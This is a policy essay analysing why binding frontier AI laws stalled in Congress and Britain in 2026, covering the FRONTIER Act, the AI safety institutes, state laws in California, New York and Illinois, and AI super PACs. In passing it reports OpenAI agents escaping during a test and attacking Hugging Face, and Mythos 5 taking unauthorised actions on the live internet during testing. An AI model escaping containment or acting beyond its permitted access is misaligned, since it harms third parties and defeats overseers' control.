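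The Hugging Face attack killed nobody and probably wouldn't have met the threshold for an emergency order. The reporting duty seems more relevant to what happened in July. The emergency power would, however, cover a developer's internal use of a model as well as the model's release. That matters because OpenAI's agents escaped during a test, and one of the models involved was an internal prototype.

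The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains. Lau and colleagues add that the revision would expand incident reporting and require audits and disclosure when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

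Trahan made the bill stricter 16 days after Democrats won both houses of Congress and almost four months after OpenAI came forward. That timing suggests the election mattered more than the incidents, though the incidents may have given her reasons for some of the changes. Democrats will not control the House until January, so passing the revised version before then would take Republican votes.

The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November, but no frontier safety bill had passed by 2 December. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Any bill that hasn't become law when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again in the next one.

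### Was there enough time?

Nineteen weeks passed between OpenAI's admission and 2 December, and Congress usually takes longer than that to respond to a disaster. The Oil Pollution Act became law 17 months after the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in March 1989, and the Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. It is therefore unremarkable that Congress had passed no binding AI law by December 2026, and too early to conclude that the incidents won't lead to one.

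Congress can move faster when its leaders want to. It passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act had a complete text in July, but having to get it through committees during an election campaign delayed them. The House was not due back until November, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

Lack of time explains the executive branch's inaction even less well. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market. A month later OpenAI's agents attacked real companies, but the administration issued no comparable order. One possible reason is that export law applies more readily to a product foreigners can use than to an internal test. Even so, the administration had shown that it could improvise when it wanted to.

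### Did divided institutions prevent a law?

Responsibility for AI was divided. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026), and the bills differed on which agency should be in charge. The FRONTIER Act would give emergency powers to the commerce secretary. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced the same day, would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

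That confusion probably slowed legislation, but it can't fully explain why no binding law passed. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill, introduced only in September, that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from costs that data centres impose. The same divided institutions could evidently advance an AI-related bill within two months. The comparison isn't perfect, because that bill also makes changes to federal construction permits that many businesses want anyway.

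### Did industry block it?

If AI companies controlled Congress, we might expect a weak federal law that overrides stricter state laws, which is roughly what trade associations have been asking for. The Computer & Communications Industry Association claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, though that estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. When Congress does nothing, state laws stay in force, and companies that want one national rule don't get it.

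The largest developers also didn't oppose every duty in the bill. Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said that both the developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. The trade association was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the bill in July, but that doesn't mean it blocked the bill.

Industry may have had more influence on the accord. The companies discussed voluntary standards with the White House all summer, and the accord let them choose their own auditors. A government that has promises from the main developers can more easily say that a law is unnecessary. To show that the companies wanted the accord for this reason, we would need evidence such as emails offering it as an alternative to legislation.

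### Did voters care?

The incidents hurt companies more than voters. No one lost their savings or had to go to hospital, and OpenAI said its models had not reached private information on the American government sites. A legislator who ignored the attack on Hugging Face would probably have heard few complaints from constituents.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined rogue agents with electricity bills and local construction, and people may have been thinking mainly about bills and construction. A poll with separate questions about agents and data centres, conducted before and after 21 July, would be much more useful. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The Senate's quick progress on the data centre bill fits Culpepper's salience theory, since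 legislators seem to have responded to problems their voters noticed.

### Presidential opposition

Trump's opposition best explains why the executive branch took no binding action. His administration's position predates the incidents. In February the White House told a Utah legislator that it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill requiring safety plans and incident reports, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In March it asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The attack on Hugging Face doesn't seem to have changed that position much.

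Trump's effect on Congress is harder to establish. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, and Republican leaders had little reason to schedule a vote on something their own party's president didn't want. They may have dropped the idea without him having to say anything, in the way Lindblom described governments anticipating business. But Obernolte, also a Republican, kept working on his bill and planning for a vote.

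The president was open to some kinds of control. His administration had used export law against Anthropic and considered an independent regulator for AI models. But he resisted a general rule that would bind all the leading developers and that he could not withdraw by himself. Congress sent him no frontier safety bill in 2026, so he never had to decide whether to sign or veto one.

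## Do expert bodies inside government lead to regulation?

Skocpol thought officials could also become more independent without a crisis, if their organisations gained staff, skills or powers. Britain and the United States both set up institutes in 2023 to test frontier AI models, so each government has had experts who could have pressed for binding rules. Neither country had a national frontier AI statute by autumn 2026.

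### How agencies win independence

*The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2020; first published 2001) explains how some American agencies became powerful between 1862 and 1928 despite the country's weak central state. Carpenter calls an agency autonomous when it acts on its own officials' wishes, and politicians and organised interests go along with it although they would have preferred something else. Such an agency needs its own aims, the expertise to carry them out, and a reputation for doing this well among several groups that have little else in common.

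The range of supporters matters because an agency with only one group behind it has to please that group. If farmers, academics and businesses all value its work, none of them can easily control it, and politicians in either party suffer politically for opposing it. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as the beliefs its various audiences hold about its capacities, intentions, history and mission.

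Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) summarises Carpenter's finding that ideas such as the parcel post, the Food and Drug Act and the agricultural extension service came from mid-level bureau chiefs, who often succeeded despite indifference or opposition in Congress. Harvey Wiley, the government chemist who campaigned for the food and drug law, had run his bureau for more than 20 years when Congress passed it in 1906. By then he had won over women's clubs, doctors, state food inspectors and some food manufacturers.

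By that standard, three years is a short time for an AI institute to lead to a law, but it is long enough to see whether the institutes were acquiring what Carpenter thinks an agency needs.

### The British institute

The British government announced a taskforce on frontier AI in April 2023, with £100 million in initial funding, and named the technology investor Ian Hogarth as its chair in June. In November, at the Bletchley Park summit, the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. Leading developers agreed at the summit that governments could test their models before release, but no law required them to allow it. In February 2025 ministers renamed the institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons, not on bias or free speech.

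The institute soon had more than 100 technical staff, some of them from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its American counterpart gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

AISI's tests have produced results that governments could not easily have got elsewhere. In May 2026 the institute tested a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks used to measure hacking ability. The model broke through the first in six of ten attempts and the second, which no model had completed before, in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The institute also estimated that the length of the cyber tasks that AI models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its estimate of every eight months the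 previous November.

### Why Britain has no frontier AI law

Before winning the July 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments legally binding and give the institute more independence from ministers. Such a bill would also have given the institute legal powers.

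The government never introduced the bill. In February 2025 the press reported that ministers were delaying it to stay in step with the new Trump administration, and by June they were planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, over which AI companies and artists were fighting bitterly. On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. The public demand for a statute was coming from parliamentarians worried about human rights, not from the government's own testers.

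The testers' public silence doesn't show that they were against a law. British civil servants can't campaign in public as Wiley did, and the testers may have privately asked ministers for a law. Their submissions to ministers in 2024 and 2025 would be much better evidence of their views.

The institute also has a practical reason to be careful. It relies on companies' goodwill to see unreleased models, so it could lose access by demanding rules they dislike. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow louder. (The EU's AI Office, by contrast, has a statute to enforce.)

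Fear of losing access may explain the institute's caution, but it doesn't explain why ministers changed their minds, since companies were still cooperating in early 2025. Investment, which Lindblom would point to, doesn't explain the change either, because ministers had wanted it just as much when they promised the bill. American technology companies did announce £31 billion of investment in Britain in September 2025, alongside an agreement between the two governments. The important change between November 2024 and February 2025 was in Washington, where an administration hostile to AI regulation took office. On present evidence, pressure from another state, or the expectation of it, best explains the timing of the first delay. But that evidence is mostly anonymous briefing, and the copyright dispute would probably have slowed the bill anyway.

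### The model Britain did not get to test

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first submitting it to the institute, according to a Financial Times report cited in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company had never left the institute out before, and it gave similar American organisations access. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that both companies would keep new models from the institute.

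Anthropic did not answer when ITPro asked for its reasons. British officials saw a wider turn to protectionism among American companies. Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı* reports that every organisation with access to Mythos 5.1 was in the United States, which suggests a general limit on foreign access more than a decision about the institute. Anthropic had good reason to be cautious about foreign access after the export directive in June. But the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra just before its release, so American law evidently didn't prevent all such testing.

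A company might also prefer testers who don't publish unflattering results. In August the institute had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic responded that the test had deliberately given the model internet access and run it without its usual safeguards. Nothing made public so far shows that such a preference affected the decision, but any correspondence between Anthropic and the Commerce Department about foreign testers would help to settle the question.

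Whatever the reason, the institute had no legal power to require testing. A British statute might not have helped much either. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic wasn't offering Mythos 5.1 there.

The government responded to the year's incidents by spending more. On 12 October it announced new measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) lists "tweaks to legislation" and new arrangements for responding to incidents among them. Twelve days later the government promised the institute another £120 million (AFP, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). Two days before that promise, governments and companies around the world had taken websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP,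 a widely used programming language. Alarm about AI was therefore increasing the state's capacity to study frontier models, but not its authority over the companies that make them.

OpenAI and Anthropic are to supply some of the new capacity, providing up to £200 million in credits for using their models in the government's biosecurity work, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. At face value that is more than the institute's extra funding, although credits cost a developer less than their list price. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warns against relying entirely on technology built overseas. That warning is hard to reconcile with accepting so much overseas technology for a security programme.

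### The American institute and its two new names

The Biden administration put its AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser, became its first director in February 2024. An unofficial wiki, EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, lists the institute's budget as $10 million both initially and in 2026. If that is right, its funding hasn't grown even though the models it tests have become far more capable.

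In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches 'Safety' in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* judged that the center's main role was more or less the same, because it would still test models and make voluntary agreements with developers.

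But its priorities changed. Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*, citing Wired, reports that staff had already been told to prioritise reducing "ideological bias" in models. Lutnick also told the centre to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". A March presentation by NIST (2026) listed the spread of AI through the American economy first among the centre's focus areas. A government can evidently use its AI experts to resist regulation as well as to write it.

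The centre was also losing the range of supporters that Carpenter thinks an agency needs. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, Oduro (2025) argues that the centre dropped the earlier institute's aim of working with academia and civil society and turned towards industry. She adds that civil society had struggled to be heard under Biden too. NIST ran a consortium of about 280 companies, universities and other organisations, which might have given the centre broader support. But in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, FedScoop reported finding no public record of the consortium's meetings or accomplishments.

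The centre was renamed for the second time in autumn 2026, after Trump's order to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’* points out that the order defined the new term to cover the same technologies as the old one. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025.

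Changes of leadership did more damage, because directors who leave within months can hardly build a coalition as Wiley did. In April 2026 the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign only days after he took charge of the centre, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some officials blamed the administration's feud with Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left after three months, and the Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering who heads the centre's parent office, took over temporarily, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

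In June, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other officials also told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out Trump's new order. The White House had already made the centre withdraw an announcement about working with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements were real, and CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes plans to test those companies' models before and after release.

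ABC News slightly overstated the case when it reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST's website carries the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, after the reported halt. It also carries guidance on handling incidents during training and testing, which must date from the autumn because it uses the "super intelligence" wording. The restriction may have applied mainly to assessments of American models. If so, the centre could still publicly criticise America's competitors but not the companies it was supposed to be checking.

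### Who took over in Washington

While the centre was losing directors, responsibility for frontier AI was moving towards security officials and the White House.

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March | David Sacks leaves his post as White House AI and crypto czar |
| April | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads much of the response to Mythos; Lutnick invites Cairncross and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to help manage the centre |
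| June | Trump's order gives the Treasury and the security agencies the design of model reviews, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) the final say on which models they cover |
| October | Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton becomes AI czar; the White House plans to have three of the centre's senior officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross |

Some officials resented the June order because they thought it gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI also defended the centre and asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities, but the centre still lost its public role. This looks like one set of officials defeating another, with a leading company on the losing side. But industry as a whole didn't lose, because other companies had reportedly wanted the intelligence agencies in charge.

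OpenAI may have valued the centre's expertise, as its chief lobbyist said. A developer would also obviously rather deal with a small civilian tester that can't block a release than with the NSA. Carpenter would worry about an agency whose main public defenders are the companies it tests, even if all its assessments are honest.

An unnamed White House official justified the October move by citing poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress the centre's findings, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring the centre more money and attention. Both could happen, since an agency can lose autonomy while the state as a whole becomes better able to act on the agency's findings. But the White House is also where Sacks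 stopped the May signing and where Nvidia's Jensen Huang won his chip sales.

Clayton's task force seems unlikely to lead to new legal powers. Under its charter, it is supposed to recommend better ways to respond to AI incidents using existing authorities, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It is also supposed to advise on the federal government's role more generally, so its report could still go beyond existing powers.

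### Where the experts come from and where they go

Officials pass Trimberger's test if they neither come from the dominant economic class nor form close ties with it after taking office. Many of the best-known people in frontier AI regulation fail one part or the other.

Hogarth had invested in AI companies, though he agreed to sell his personal holdings in developers of these models. Jade Leung, who became vice-chair of the AI Security Institute in September 2026 (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), had worked at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had also worked at OpenAI and joined the institute from Google DeepMind. Rishi Sunak, who created the taskforce as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though he said he would give the pay to charity. Elizabeth Kelly came to the US institute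 from the White House, but joined Anthropic after leaving.

The American officials who gained influence in 2025 and 2026 had closer ties to investors than to laboratories. Sriram Krishnan, the senior AI adviser who also left in 2026, was a venture capitalist like Sacks. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Clayton's task force, used to be managing partner of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large stakes in AI. In November Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, a Palantir executive, to run the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps design the model reviews. LoSapio appears never to have worked in government, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *Palantir CISO chosen to lead US cyber security effort*, which adds that the White House seems to be sidelining the agency on AI security.

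These prominent people are not a representative sample, and nobody seems to have published a count of how many testers come from AI companies or later join them. Trimberger was also writing about landowners and industrialists, not research engineers. Holding shares in a developer matters more than having worked there. An engineer who left with no financial stake is better insulated from the company's interests than a career official whose savings are in its stock, while an engineer who still holds options worth millions is hardly insulated at all.

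### Can a government have one without the other?

One objection to Trimberger's test is that a government can't avoid ties to AI companies without giving up expertise. That seems mostly right for the most technical posts. It's less convincing for directors, since the Commerce Department could put an academic engineer in charge, or for the president's political advisers, who don't test AI models. Governments can also make staff sell their shares, delay their return to industry and recruit from several rival companies so that no single employer's outlook dominates. These measures all have drawbacks. For example, an engineer who has to give up valuable shares for a civil service salary may stay in her current job.

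Ties to industry also don't always make officials friendlier to companies. Some researchers leave laboratories because they think the work is dangerous, and former insiders know which claims to doubt. The British institute employed people from the laboratories and still published an embarrassing account of Mythos 5. In Washington, the former Anthropic researcher lost his job within days, while venture capitalists held senior White House posts for more than a year. If he lost his job because of the feud, the administration was screening for political loyalty rather than independence from industry.

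The institutes' dependence on developers for access to models seems a bigger problem than their staff's career ties to industry. Even an institute whose experts have no such ties can't test a model that a developer withholds. A legal right to access models before release would probably do more for the institutes' independence than stricter hiring rules.

### What the institutes contributed to regulation

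There is little evidence that either institute initiated a binding rule. The measure most likely to have begun with one of them, binding or not, is Trump's order of 2 June, because its early-access reviews extended testing that the American centre was already doing by agreement. But only the Treasury, the White House and outside writers are known to have pushed for the order, and it gave much of the work to other agencies. A proposal for such reviews written inside the centre before April 2026 would suggest that the idea began there.

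Both bodies supplied evidence. The British institute's tests of GPT-5.5 supported Anthropic's warnings while American officials were drafting the order, but no published document shows that the drafters relied on the tests. The institute may so far have contributed more to an American measure than to a British one, though that would be surprising.

Testing has also substituted for rules in both countries. In the United States, voluntary testing continued after Trump ended Biden's compulsory reporting in January 2025, so it took the place of an existing legal duty. In Britain, it filled the gap left by a law that ministers had only promised. The institute was already eight months old when Labour won the election, and Kyle meant to strengthen it in the same bill, so it didn't stop ministers from planning to legislate. It more likely made the delay easier to defend, because ministers could point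 to the testing and pay for more of it after each new alarm.

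## Why have US states passed laws that Congress has not?

While the British and US federal governments relied on voluntary testing, three US states passed binding laws on frontier AI. California passed its law in September 2025, New York in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. The alarms of 2026 can't explain the first two laws, which passed before them. All three laws require less of developers than SB 1047, a California bill that the legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed.

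### From veto to law in California

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or used very large amounts of computing power, according to Legal Dive. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down the models they controlled. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares the main state bills, notes that SB 1047 would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

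OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The changes removed a proposed state agency for frontier models and limited the attorney general's power to sue before a model had done any harm. The State Assembly passed the bill by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, and groups including the Chamber of Commerce urged Newsom to veto it. He vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

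Newsom objected that SB 1047 regulated models by their size and not by their use. He argued that it would apply strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model and miss smaller, specialised models that could be just as dangerous (Office of the Governor of California, *SB 1047 Veto Message*, 2024). This is a reasonable criticism of size thresholds, but it can't fully explain the veto, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them.

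Governor Gavin Newsom wasn't against regulating AI in general. He had signed 17 other AI bills in the weeks before he vetoed California's SB 1047, according to Fortune (2024). He also pointed out that 32 of the world's 50 largest AI companies were based in California. He meant that the state had a part to play in regulating them, but having so many of them in the state also gives a governor a lot to lose by upsetting them.

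After the veto, Newsom asked a group of researchers led by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li to advise on future rules. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, so she would fail Trimberger's test of insulation. The group's June 2025 report nevertheless went further than companies might have hoped, recommending more transparency and testing by independent experts.

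In July Wiener added mandatory outside evaluation to his new bill, SB 53, but the final text only requires developers to disclose whether they use outside evaluators. The timing suggests that the report helped get the evaluation requirement added. It doesn't show who got the requirement removed, though companies' letters to legislators from August and September 2025 might.

SB 53 imposes publication and reporting duties and protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require a way to shut models down. The leading developers had already published their own safety frameworks, so the law mostly turned existing practice into a legal duty. CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

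Companies were also friendlier to SB 53. Anthropic published its own proposal for transparency rules while legislators were debating the bill, which it endorsed in September. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Some trade associations remained opposed. Wiener had introduced SB 1047 more than a year before Anthropic made its proposal, so the company didn't put the subject on the agenda, but SB 53 is much closer to its preferences than SB 1047 was.

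OpenAI and Anthropic also backed two California bills on outside assessment. As introduced in 2025, AB 1405 would have set up a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models, and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. That protection could be worth far more than the cost of certification, so support for SB 813 in that form is weak evidence that companies had accepted a burden.

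### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes as a condition of signing it, bringing the law close to California's. OpenAI and Anthropic then expressed support for it while asking for a federal law.

| Bill | Outcome | Main duties | Outside audits | Removed or reduced along the way |
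|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed September 2024 | Safety protocol, ability to shut models down | Compulsory | A new state agency, most power to sue before harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Developers disclose whether they use them | Compulsory audits |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | Developers disclose whether they use them | Compulsory audits, a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, nine-tenths of the maximum fines |
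| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, whistleblower protection | Compulsory every year from 2028 | Compulsory audits survived, but start a year after the law takes effect |

Illinois requires audits for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which the California and New York laws do not (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Otherwise the law closely follows the California and New York models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

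The Illinois Senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 22 May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and the House passed it unanimously five days later (Varona, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, 2026). Legislators rarely agree this widely when a powerful industry is fighting a bill hard. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April may have won the bill some votes. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face only after Governor JB Pritzker had signed the bill, so that attack could not have influenced the votes.

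Illinois may have been able to demand more because few frontier developers have their headquarters there, so its governor had less reason than Newsom to worry about their investment. But Illinois also acted last, when companies were already preparing to comply with similar laws and some had become more open to outside auditing. We can't determine from one state which factor mattered more.

Laws in three states are enough to affect the whole country. Lawmakers estimate that these states account for about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers offer the same models nationwide, so Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws together already form a national standard in practice. A developer that moved its offices to Texas would still have to comply or give up its customers in those states. Threatening to leave is therefore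 less effective against these laws than against a tax on offices or data centres.

### Washington's attempts to stop the states

The federal government tried to block state AI laws before it had any of its own. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

That vote is one of the clearest defeats in Congress for AI companies, many of which wanted preemption, but it had little to do with frontier AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the provision, worried that it would let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". She had earlier agreed to a shorter moratorium, then changed her mind. The Cato Institute quotes her as saying that Congress had "proven that they cannot legislate on emerging technology".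 Senators were protecting many kinds of state law, some of which had well-organised defenders, and several probably joined the majority only once the moratorium was certain to lose.

Trump then tried to override state AI laws without Congress. His order of 11 December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous. But an executive order can't cancel a state law, so he still needed Congress to pass a statute or judges to agree with him. In March 2026, the White House requested a national standard that would preempt existing and future state rules.

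The order did not stop Hochul from signing the RAISE Act later in December, and it did not stop Pritzker either. It may have had more effect on Republicans, such as the sponsor of the Utah bill that the White House opposed in February, because they have more to fear from a Republican president.

Supporters of federal preemption say that companies can't be expected to follow 50 different sets of rules. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, examined AI laws that states enacted between 2023 and 2025 and found that they were much more alike than this suggests. The institute treats the similarity as evidence of what Americans want, but it can also result from legislators copying other states' laws, as Illinois did.

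WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that Congress and the president should be passing similar laws but had been unwilling. The moratorium's failure supports a slightly different explanation, that Congress was too divided over AI to regulate companies or to stop the states from doing so.

### Money and party control in the states

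In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 AI bills from all 50 states. They compared states by age, income, poverty, the governor's party and the electorate's political leaning. They used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that occur with an outcome instead of estimating each condition's separate effect.

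States tended to introduce many AI bills if they had either a younger population and a Democratic-leaning electorate, or high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois have both combinations. Republican-leaning states introduced fewer bills, as did states whose populations were both older and poorer. Denford and colleagues conclude that some states lack the resources to regulate AI, while others could but choose not to.

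This fits the idea that state capacity matters, but only loosely. Income per person is a rough measure of what a government can afford, and doesn't show whether its legislators have staff who understand AI. The study also counts bills introduced, not passed, and covers every kind of AI bill, including those on deepfakes. It says in one place that its data cover the 2025 legislative sessions, and in another that they cover January 2023 to October 2025.

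*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a follow-up by the same team, found that bills on responsible governance passed most often, 38.6% of the time, compared with 15.5% for bills on transparency and trust. One combination associated with bills not passing was high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate. This is surprising because similar states introduce the most bills. Denford and colleagues suspect that powerful technology companies persuade legislators in these states to stall, but they have no data on lobbying.

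Part of the result has a simpler explanation. The analysis counts bills still pending in October 2025 as not passed, even though California and New York let bills carry over into a second year. The follow-up also found fewer failed bills in states with stronger business environments, perhaps because companies there help to write them. It uses six conditions, which can combine in 64 ways, to explain differences between only 50 states. The patterns are therefore only suggestive.

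The party pattern also looks weaker for frontier AI laws. All three states had Democratic governors and legislatures, but the Illinois bill could not have passed as it did without Republican votes.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Some of the industry's investors tried to make politicians afraid to regulate, mainly through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). That is more than ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on federal lobbying in the first half of the year.

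The money came from two opposing networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. Public First wants stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that the money not be used for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network $1 million himself.

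Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in a safely Democratic Manhattan district. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* compares this to the cryptocurrency industry's 2024 campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown, which spent more than $40 million to defeat him and served as a warning to other politicians.

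Groups that favoured AI safety rules then spent more than $19 million supporting Bores. Over $13 million of that came from the Public First network, and most of the rest came from a cryptocurrency billionaire who had invested in Anthropic and a group backed by AI workers. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the race as a contest between two parts of the industry.

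Bores lost the primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by roughly 35% to 39%. It's hard to say whether the money decided the race, because Lasher also had the support of the retiring congressman and Governor Hochul, and at least $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Bores's chance of winning on a prediction market rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so the attacks may have helped him by making him better known.

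Lasher's win was also a poor result for anyone hoping to avoid regulation. He supported a national moratorium on building data centres, and said in his victory speech that he would not be "taking my cues" from either of the big AI companies.

A campaign like this succeeds if it makes other politicians more cautious, whoever wins the seat. There's little sign that this happened in the states. The Illinois legislature passed its law while the campaign was under way, and Pritzker signed it 13 days after Bores lost. Members of Congress may have been more easily frightened, since the super PACs were spending on their elections and not on state legislators' elections. Evidence for this would be members who dropped or softened a bill after the summer of 2025.

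### What voters decided in November

Sledge found that by late October the two networks had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general election races, and observers told him the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's largest outlay was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

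Most Republicans backed by either network lost, but Republicans generally did badly in 2026. Democrats had won 260 of the 435 House seats by 4 December (Lee, 2026, *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years*). Two Louisiana seats go to runoffs on 12 December, so there is no complete certified result yet. Democrats also won 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to CNA's *US Democrats reach 260 House seats after midterm elections*, which attributes the result to the cost of living and the war against Iran.

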